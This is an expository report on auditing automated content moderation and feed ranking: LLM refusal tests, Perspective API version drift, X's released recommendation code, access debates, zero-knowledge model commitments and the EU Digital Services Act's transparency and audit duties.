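Chance can also produce an apparent change, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion queries 100 times with GPT-4.1. The model refused to repeat the page "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. At that rate, an auditor who ran the query only once would have a one in four chance of seeing no refusal. An auditor who finds a change should therefore repeat the query before reporting it.

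Perspective API is an example of a system that many researchers rely on but can't keep fixed. Jigsaw has offered it free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update or providing version numbers that researchers could select.

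The review describes a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of texts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed in the other direction, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in another benchmark. A developer who compared an old score with a new one could have credited a model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective.

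Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. The review preserves some of the evidence by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to analyse those scores, but nobody will be able to submit a new counterfactual pair or check an old result with the original system. Replacements can have the same problem with versions. OpenAI, for example, offers its moderation model under a name that ends in "latest" and can change the model behind that name.

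### Why a test seldom reveals the cause

Suppose an audit shows that a platform removes 10% of acceptable posts in one dialect and 4% in another. Annotators may have mislabeled posts in the first dialect, or the training data may have contained too few of them. The platform may use a threshold that suits only the second dialect, or a word list may remove posts before they reach the classifier. Any of these could produce the same two percentages, but they require different corrections, and new labels would not help if the word list were responsible.

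Scores can narrow the possibilities. If the classifier ranks posts in both dialects equally well but gives one dialect higher scores, separate thresholds might solve much of the problem. But many systems return only a verdict. Chance and Chang describe WildGuard, a moderation model trained on 13 categories of harm. It reports whether a text is harmful but not which category applies, so a tester can't tell which part of the policy led to the flag.

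Changing the input can show what a system responds to. In the Twitch audit, adding slurs caused AutoMod to block messages it had previously let through. But a simple word list and a neural network that had learned to overreact to slurs would produce the same result, so the researchers could recommend that Twitch improve its handling of context but couldn't identify which component needed to change.

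Perspective's biases are similarly hard to trace. The review cites a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, and outsiders can't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw caused the difference.

A system's own explanation may not establish why it made a decision either. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China and gave the page's length as one reason, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which the model had repeated a longer page.

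Comparing a model's explanations across counterfactual pairs is more informative than reading them one at a time. Wang and Song did this for the 30 hateful sentence templates that Hy4 missed when they named women. For 22 of them, Hy4's explanations described the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for the same sentence about at least one other group. This shows that the stated criterion changed with the group, though not that the criterion caused the verdict.

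The cause is clearer when an auditor can also change the policy. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. The change in the prompt and the model's explanation both point to this omission as the cause. Wang and Song could run this test because they wrote the prompt. On a platform, only the company can change the policy given to its LLM moderator, so an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation.

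## Inspecting a platform's code and model weights

Reading a platform's code can reveal things that outside tests usually can't, such as a word list that removes posts before they reach the classifier. Outsiders rarely get to read that code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, an audit of news apps, inspected source code directly. X is an exception among large platforms. It published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in March 2023, when it was still Twitter, and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version to find out how much an outsider can learn from such a release.

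### Working backwards from the feed

The 2025 code has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer first used X's public statements to list components that were supposedly live or new, such as those involving Grok, X's large language model. They then started at the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, rather than reading the code from beginning to end.

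The researchers checked each component's reachability, meaning whether the current feed can run that code. Repositories often contain old, unused code, and an auditor who mistakes it for live code will report on mechanisms the platform has abandoned. The researchers set unreachable code aside and traced the inputs of the rest upstream until they found the source in the repository or reached a dead-end, where running code depends on something X has not released.

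They then sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | A factor that lowers the scores of posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's annotations of posts |
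| Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds |

### A reply on its way to a stranger's feed

To show how the tiers combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's code would score a reply from a user who pays for a blue checkmark, for a viewer who doesn't follow that user.

1. **Sourcing.** The code gathers about 1,700 posts for the viewer. One component collects posts by unfamiliar accounts from about 35 sources. Settings outside the release determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies.
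2. **Early filters.** The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and it can't be a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen. These rules are fully inspectable.
3. **Added information.** Outside services supply the author's checkmark status, a measure of how well the post suits the viewer and, if X has turned them on, Grok's annotations.
4. **Ranking.** A model named Navi predicts the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Navi is interface only, and the weights are parameter-dependent.
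5. **Rescoring.** The code lowers the score once because the viewer doesn't follow the author and again because the post is a reply. With the default values, the final score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the original.
6. **Late filters and mixing.** Four optional filters remove posts that Grok has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The code then combines the remaining posts with advertisements and other items.

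The 0.5625 is a default, and X can use other values in the running system. It applies to the score, not to the size of the audience. Suppose a reply's score falls from 0.16 to 0.09. The viewer still sees the reply, only further down, if a post needs 0.08 to get into the feed, but never sees it if a post needs 0.10. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, analyses the 2023 release, where the same distinction matters.

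### What the 2025 code left out

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, including both ranking models, the settings that turn whole components on or off, and the entire product behind a row of videos in the feed.

Auditors can't learn the values of X's ranking weights from its code. The code contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default. Those defaults would give every post a score of zero, so X must supply other values when the system runs. The code does limit the range of each weight, but 22 of them can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000. An auditor therefore can't tell whether X rewards or penalises a post for the corresponding reactions, let alone by how much. The weight for reports is one of the few with a fixed direction, since it can't be above zero.

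The release also does not define any of the 13 annotations that Grok can attach to a post, which include whether the post is spam, whether it is low quality and how much it resembles "slop". If Grok labelled harmless posts in one dialect as spam more often than harmless posts in other dialects, the filter would remove them from feeds, but an auditor reading the code would see only a reasonable-looking rule that removes spam.

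Grok also labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and the researchers found no released filter or ranking step that uses it. But the system can count how many posts of each kind it shows a viewer and log the counts with the viewer's ID. The logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what it does with the records.

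The code shows more about the blue checkmark, whose design contributed to an EU fine against X in 2025. In the first 2023 release, the code multiplied the scores of a paying author's posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer has those multipliers, but checkmark status is still an input to Navi. The auditors could therefore establish that paying may affect a post's rank, but not by how much or whether it raises or lowers the rank.

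The reachability check prevented a number of false findings. Files from 2023 read 36 parameters that the 2025 release doesn't define, but the current feed never runs those files, so the missing definitions don't affect it. One of the parameters had let posts by verified authors skip a check on whether anyone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author. Without the reachability check, an auditor might have reported that paying users still have this privilege and that the release omits its value.

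Bekavac and Mayer note that all of these findings concern the released code. They can't tell which parts X runs, how often a filter removes something, or what effect any mechanism has on real feeds.

### Why Grok made the system harder to inspect

X's 2023 release included training code for a classifier that detected abuse. The classifier was based on a multilingual version of BERT, and X published its eight labels but not its weights or training data. With the weights, a researcher could have run the classifier on any post and used techniques for inspecting its internal features.

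In the 2025 code, no released pipeline uses that classifier, and the optional filters use Grok's annotations instead. An auditor can read the filters, but the model, prompt and definitions behind the annotations are all missing. The auditor can therefore see what happens to a post labelled "violent" but not what counts as violent. Bekavac and Mayer estimate that if X published the prompts and measured each label's accuracy publicly, the annotations would move from "interface only" to "parameter-dependent".

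They also argue that a post's label can't be reliably reproduced when a language model assigns it. Grok annotates a post once, and the system stores the result. An auditor who later runs Grok on the same post may get a different label, which would make it hard to establish why the post disappeared from feeds.

A platform can do much to reduce that problem. It can set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, and keep the original output with the model version and prompt so that the auditor has a record to check. The older classifier was also hard to explain. A language model could be easier to audit in one respect, because its prompt may contain a written policy, but X lost that advantage by keeping the prompt secret.

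### What X published in 2026

In January 2026, X released a rewritten recommendation system in a separate repository, which it expanded in May and August. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse that repository. The later releases fill some of the gaps in the 2025 code.

The ranking model in the new system is Phoenix, a neural network based on Grok's design. X's documentation from May, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), states that the company had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This makes the code shorter but less informative, because preferences that engineers once wrote as rules are now encoded in the trained weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether publishing part of X's code will provide clarity, partly because it is unclear what role Grok plays in prioritising posts. The May release included a trained two-layer miniature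 of Phoenix, which lets outsiders run the code but is not the model that ranks X's feed.

The release of 13 August went much further. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, it included the working ranking weights, the code that trains and runs Phoenix, and the filters that limit a post's visibility. These are some of the weights:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
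|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing a copied link | 20 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 / 0.5 = 468. X's developers added a correction the next day. The weights apply to the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react in each way, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose Phoenix predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.005% chance of a report. The score is

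0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.00005 × 234 = 0.0633

The possible report lowers the score by about 16%, from 0.075 to about 0.063. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, the code multiplies that score by 0.75, as in the 2025 defaults, which gives about 0.047.

The August release also shows how a post can lose most of its reach while staying online. Antipov describes labels that keep a post visible to the author's followers but exclude it from recommendations to strangers. X began offering some users a file counting the labels it had applied to their account and posts over the past month. The woman who posted about the bus might learn from this file that X had restricted something for hateful content, but not what in her post caused the label.

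How much this changes the audit's findings varies:

| Finding about the 2025 code | After the August 2026 release |
|---|---|
| The ranking weights default to zero | X has published working values |
| The ranking models are missing | Code for Phoenix is available, but not the trained weights of the live model |
| Grok's labels have no published definition | More of the surrounding code is available, but not the prompts |
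| Unused old code looks like live code | Someone would have to repeat the reachability check |

The two entries about missing weights and prompts rely on *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, which also lists several severity thresholds that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. The last row may matter more than before. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that the published codebase had grown 10 to 15 times larger. The May version contained only Rust and Python, but Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, puts Scala at about 24% in August. Scala was one of the older repository's two main languages, so the new release may include some of the older code.

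Nobody outside X can confirm from the repository that the published code and weights are the ones that run. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk promised in July to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the live system. Pensler notes that unnamed academics saw the August code before X published it. That is a useful step, but it doesn't show that the code matches what X's servers are running.

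### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need both white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and details of how the developer uses the system.

They argue that black-box tests find only the failures that an auditor happens to trigger. Suppose an auditor wants to know which single-word change would make a hate speech classifier miss a 30-word post. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the auditor would need about 1.5 million queries to test every possible change. With white-box access, one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of every change, and the auditor can then test the most promising ones.

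Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. The auditors of Twitch, for example, couldn't tell which component was oversensitive to slurs. But even with full access to a model's weights, an auditor may not find every hidden behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper goes too far in saying the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, since a platform could recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently. It accepts that some audits need deeper access and raises the question of which ones.

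The X audit suggests that the two positions are closer than they look. Bekavac and Mayer had hundreds of thousands of lines of code but still couldn't measure the effect of the checkmark. They propose measuring it by comparing Navi's scores for matched posts with the checkmark input switched on and off. This counterfactual pair requires only black-box access, but to one component inside the system rather than to the whole feed. For many questions about content decisions, being able to query each component separately may be more useful than having a copy of its weights.

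Platforms have three main objections to deeper access. One is that a ranking model is expensive to build, and a competitor with its weights could copy it. This is a good reason not to publish the weights, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on the platform's own computers. Casper and colleagues propose legal, technical and physical safeguards of this kind. X's decision to publish its ranking weights also makes it harder for other platforms to argue that theirs must stay secret.

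The privacy risk depends on what an auditor inspects. A list of 30 ranking weights contains no personal information, but training posts, viewing logs and the numbers that some recommendation models learn for each account can reveal a great deal about individuals. Auditors can often use artificial posts and accounts instead, but not when they are studying how a system treated real users.

The third objection is that access helps people evade moderation. A spammer who has a classifier's weights can test thousands of versions of a message without the platform seeing them, then post only one that scores below the threshold. The Knight First Amendment Institute raises a related risk, that people could use published code to game a ranking system. But secrecy provides only limited protection. In the Twitch audit, small changes to spelling defeated AutoMod even though the auditors had only black-box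 access, and a platform that uses a freely available model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can't keep the model's original weights secret.

Most of these risks come from publication, so giving a few auditors confidential access avoids much of the danger. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives approved researchers a way to get non-public data. But other researchers can't repeat the auditors' work, so everyone else has to trust their account. The dead-ends are also useful here, since each one is a specific item to request.

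### Proving which model ran

A platform could show auditors one model and use another on its users. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the secrets behind it, can address part of this problem.

The platform first publishes a commitment to its model:

c = Commit(W, r)

Here W is the list of weights, r is a secret random number and c is a short string. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the platform can't later find different weights that produce the same string. When the model gives a post x the score y, the platform computes a proof that it knows a W and an r for which both of these hold:

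c = Commit(W, r) and y = f(x, W)

Anyone with c, x, y and the proof can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the platform had used another model that gave a different score, producing a valid proof for that score would be practically impossible.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers v and test whether

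A(Bv) = Cv

Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion steps by the ordinary method, while the test takes about 50 million. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass if the verifier draws v from a large enough range of numbers. Practical proof systems build on similar random checks and add steps to hide the weights. They also work with whole numbers, so engineers have to round the network's values, which could change the verdict on a post close to the threshold.

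Producing the proof takes the most computation. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, according to its developers. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving every decision on a platform with 10 million posts a day would require more than 100,000 machines running constantly, though newer systems may be faster.

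Random checks would take far less computation. The platform could commit to its model and publish a commitment to each day's scores. An auditor would then choose 300 posts at random and ask for proofs, which would take one machine about 75 hours to produce. If the platform had falsified 1% of the scores, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The platform has to commit before it learns which posts the auditor will choose; otherwise, it could use the approved model only for those posts.

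Such proofs would partly answer doubts about whether X runs the model it has published. An auditor could also examine a secret model under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that the commitment matches it. Outsiders could then check later decisions against the inspected model. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it does not show that the platform supplied the right post and context as input or acted on the score.

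A valid proof also does not show that the model is fair. Classifier B was biased, flagging every post that named a particular ethnic group, but its proofs would still be valid because each would confirm only that the committed model had flagged the post.

Platforms can also prove some statements about bias. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system in which a company commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then proves the results of calculations that an auditor requests. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) covers proofs of a model's accuracy. A platform could similarly prove that its classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the acceptable posts about Muslims and 4% of those about Christians in a test set. The proof would guarantee that the rates were calculated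 correctly, but they would be only as reliable as the test set's labels.

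## What EU law requires platforms to explain and have audited

X chose what to publish about its ranking system and could stop at any time. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some disclosure compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. The European Commission designates these services and can fine them for breaking the rules. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026.

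Five of the DSA's articles matter most for explaining and auditing content decisions:

| Article | Who has to comply | What they have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Services that host users' content | Reasons to the user for each restriction |
| 27 | Online platforms, except the smallest | The main parameters of recommender systems |
| 34 | Very large services | A yearly assessment of systemic risks |
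| 37 | Very large services | A yearly independent audit |
| 40 | Very large services | Data for regulators and approved researchers |

None of them requires a platform to publish a model's weights or to trace a verdict through the network.

### Reasons for each restriction

If the woman who posted about the bus lives in the EU and the platform removes her post, Article 17 entitles her to a statement of reasons. Under the legal text, published by the Council of the EU, the statement has to cover:

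- what the platform did to the post and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone had reported the post
- any use of automated means to detect the post or make the decision
- the law or platform rule that it applied, and why the post breaks it
- how she can challenge the decision.

The duty also covers demotion, so a platform that lowers a post in the feed for breaking its terms has to tell the author. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a platform demotes a post it considers borderline but permitted, since Article 17 covers only content that the platform regards as illegal or incompatible with its terms.

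Most of this list concerns the justification for a decision, not what caused the model's score. The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", but the article does not specify whether they must cover how a particular word affected the score.

Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely solely on automation. This limits how far a company such as Meta can replace human reviewers in the EU. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, though its decisions are not binding.

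In the DSA's first two years, users contested about 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). Settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, though they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes. Users choose which decisions to contest, so neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions.

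### A public database without the posts

Platforms also have to send their statements of reasons to a public database. The entries exclude the posts to protect users' privacy, so a researcher can see that a platform removed something as hate speech but can't check whether it was hate speech. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database has a required free-text field for the facts behind each decision, but the field's usefulness depends largely on what platforms write there.

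Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that over 99.8% of statements refer to the platform's own terms and not to a law. They argue that the database's design encourages vague answers. One of its 17 categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which includes nudity and prohibited goods. Prohibited products also have their own category, but anything that breaks a platform's rule against them also violates its terms, so both categories are correct and the platform can choose the vaguer one.

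Platforms made little progress in the database's first year. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from eight social networks in 2024. The average share that gave a generic reason, "scope of platform service", fell only from 42.7% to 41.0%. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields. X reported that it made 99% of its decisions manually, yet with no delay after the content was published. The researchers consider this implausible, particularly because most of the decisions concerned synthetic media, which is hard to detect by hand.

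The Commission then introduced standard templates for the summary reports that platforms publish alongside the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports with 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The two sources should agree on how often a platform enforced its terms on its own initiative, but for some platforms they were far apart:

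| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

Facebook's and Instagram's reports matched their database entries more closely on the number of actions than on who had made the decisions. The reports described extensive automated moderation, but neither platform marked any database entry as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the same contradiction. If the statements sent to users contain the same information as the database entries, some people may not learn that software alone removed their posts.

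### Error rates that platforms calculate themselves

Article 15 requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The new templates ask for accuracy, precision and recall, where recall is the share of violations that the system catches. These are some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
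|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's figures show how little accuracy can reveal about whether a system catches violations. If all three figures describe the same posts, about 1.1% of the posts broke the rules, and YouTube's systems caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations. A program that never flagged anything would also have classified about 98.9% of the posts correctly. A recall of 15 in 10,000 is so low that YouTube may have defined the term unusually.

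The figures are also hard to compare with others from the same company. Instagram's report gives a precision of 97% for the second half of 2025, while Meta's figure for the third quarter was "more than 87%". Both may be correct, since Meta's figure is global and includes decisions by human reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work for Meta, point out that the DSA doesn't define accuracy. A platform could have people check a random sample of its decisions, or it could count every decision as accurate unless a user got it reversed. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, of which 100,000 are wrong, and reverses 20,000 on appeal. By the second method, its error rate is 2% instead of 10%. If it becomes stricter about appeals and reverses only 10,000, the reported rate falls to 1%, although the classifier has not improved.

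They propose using appeals as a minimum instead. Each genuine reversal is a mistake that the platform has admitted, so

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

where ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as posts restored as a goodwill gesture. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not genuine. This works even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because mistakes that nobody contests can only make the true number higher.

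The DSA does not require platforms to set such a target in advance, so there is usually nothing to test. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could choose an easy target, and that separate targets for every policy, country and language would add to the reporting burden. Their method also can't detect discrimination. If speakers of a minority dialect rarely appeal, few decisions will be reversed even if the classifier often misjudges their posts.

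Error rates by language would reveal more about bias, and very large platforms must publish them for all 24 official EU languages. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram did. X covered seven languages, while TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Even if every platform complied, the figures would leave out dialects and languages that are not official in the EU, such as Arabic, in which Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms once performed badly.

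### Reasons for recommendations

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Very large platforms must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the law doesn't define key terms such as "most significant".

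A deep network's parameters are hard to describe in this way. A platform can truthfully list the inputs, such as a user's past likes and viewing time. But in a system like X's Phoenix, which learns from those inputs without hand-written rules, the importance of each input varies from one user and post to the next, so a general description in the terms and conditions can't explain why a particular video appeared in someone's feed.

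TikTok went further and added reasons to individual videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these reasons with the behaviour of automated accounts. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave it the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of recommended videos. Other reasons were generic, such as a video's popularity in the user's country.

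The researchers could identify the false reasons without access to the ranking model because they knew everything the account had done. An ordinary user, especially one who comments often, might have believed the same reason. For a frequent commenter, the reason could accurately describe their activity but have had no effect on TikTok's recommendation. Testing that would require changing the comment history and checking whether the recommendations changed. The feature had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, so these results may not apply to TikTok's current explanations.

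Data protection law may give users stronger rights. Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. It was uncertain whether these rules could apply to recommendations, since a feed only ranks content.

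In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this question in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines state that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22, notably when it can have serious consequences. Recommending a stream of self-harm videos to a depressed teenager might qualify, while recommending a cooking video is unlikely to. The guidelines also advise platforms not to nudge users towards the profiling option, and to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has it switched off.

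Even where Article 22 applies, a platform might only list the data it used and describe the system in general terms. It would still have to run tests to find out which data changed a particular recommendation.

### Assessing the risk of bias

Article 34 is the part of the DSA that most directly addresses biased moderation. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) summarises it as a duty to identify, analyse and assess risks that arise from how a service is built and used. These include risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, and platforms must consider how their moderation and recommender systems contribute to them. A classifier that wrongly removes far more posts in one dialect than in another would be an obvious risk to assess.

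But the article doesn't prescribe a measure of bias. A platform could publish false positive rates for each group, or describe its policies and conclude that the remaining risk is low. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the latest assessments and audits don't establish whether companies keep users safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear how many it had missed.

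### The first independent audits

Under Article 37, very large platforms must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance every year, and must publish the report. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules. Auditors can use documents, databases, interviews and tests as evidence, so they can test a model directly. The European Commission expected the reports to bring "a step-change" in transparency and give the public a basis for comparing platforms.

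Solarova and colleagues examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. KPMG audited TikTok, and EY audited the other three. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect records and samples of code, interview managers, watch procedures, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves.

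These methods work well for systems that rarely change. If a company requires two signatures for every large payment, an auditor can check the rule and a sample of payments, and the control will probably work the same way the next day. But a recommender system may behave differently after engineers retrain it or users' habits shift, even if its settings page stays the same.

The researchers compared how the auditors had checked three duties that involve algorithms. Two of them show how much the methods differed:

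| Platform and auditor | Do users' choices affect recommendations? | Can the platform tell which users are minors? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options and found an influence, but gave no measure of its size | Reported "reasonable accuracy" without figures |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Relied on the age that users had stated |
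| TikTok, KPMG | Could not get enough evidence about all changes during the audit period | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors because of a Commission investigation |

EY's check of YouTube came closest to testing the model's behaviour, but without a measure of the effect, a reader can't tell whether choosing an option changed half of the recommendations or one in a hundred. The check on Facebook and Instagram would not have revealed an option that did nothing. The reports on those two platforms were also nearly identical.

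KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not assess something, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues worry that this treats candour as worse than unsupported confidence. But an auditor who lacks sufficient evidence should not give a clean opinion, so KPMG's negative conclusions may have been right. It is harder to tell what evidence EY had for its more confident conclusions.

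Some of that evidence may be in the confidential versions of the reports, which the researchers did not have. The auditors also had little guidance, because the DSA sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. Stricter standards would make reports easier to compare, but Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid ones might not suit every platform or keep up with changing systems. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which raises concerns about the auditors' independence.

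The researchers recommend adding tests with scripted accounts, a method they themselves work on. An auditor could create accounts that differ only in their stated age and count how many personalised advertisements each receives. This would measure what the system does over several weeks. None of the three duties studied concerned removing posts, so the findings don't show how well auditors examine content classifiers.

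### The audits of 2026

Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. In an audit published in late 2026, FTI Consulting rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore rule against the company that pays it, but FTI could judge the absence of age verification without testing a neural network.

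Child safety is the main topic of this year's risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Bias in content moderation was not among them. It is unclear whether any auditor tested a moderation model directly in 2026 or compared its error rates across groups or dialects, so a positive audit opinion alone is not evidence that a platform's classifiers are unbiased.

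### Data for researchers and the fine on X

Researchers could run such comparisons themselves if platforms gave them the data. Under Article 40 of the *Digital Services Act*, they can request it in two ways. Qualifying researchers can request data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and their view counts. To get non-public data, they need approval from a national authority and a project that studies systemic risks in the EU. Under Recital 124, the country where the platform is established is responsible for this vetting. Regulators can also require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

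An approved team could use the second route to study bias, for example by requesting a classifier's scores for thousands of acceptable posts and comparing its false positive rates for two dialects. But past scores would not let the team submit counterfactual pairs or inspect the model's activations. A platform can also ask the authority to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

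Access has been difficult in practice. Trujillo and colleagues cite 2024 research that found substantial barriers. In October 2026, Ranucci and colleagues still wrote that access under Article 40 "has not proved reliable", which is partly why they studied platforms' terms and conditions.

Researcher access was also part of the first fine under the DSA. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. An anonymous Japanese page, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, lists them and links to the Commission's announcement. X had sold blue checkmarks without meaningful identity checks, a design the Commission considered deceptive. Its advertising archive lacked information that researchers need to detect scams, and X barred researchers from accessing public data. None of the breaches concerned the accuracy or bias of X's moderation.

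X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU was enforcing its law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". In July, the Commission accepted measures that X had proposed to remedy its infringements, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Three months later, Ranucci and colleagues described access across platforms as unreliable.

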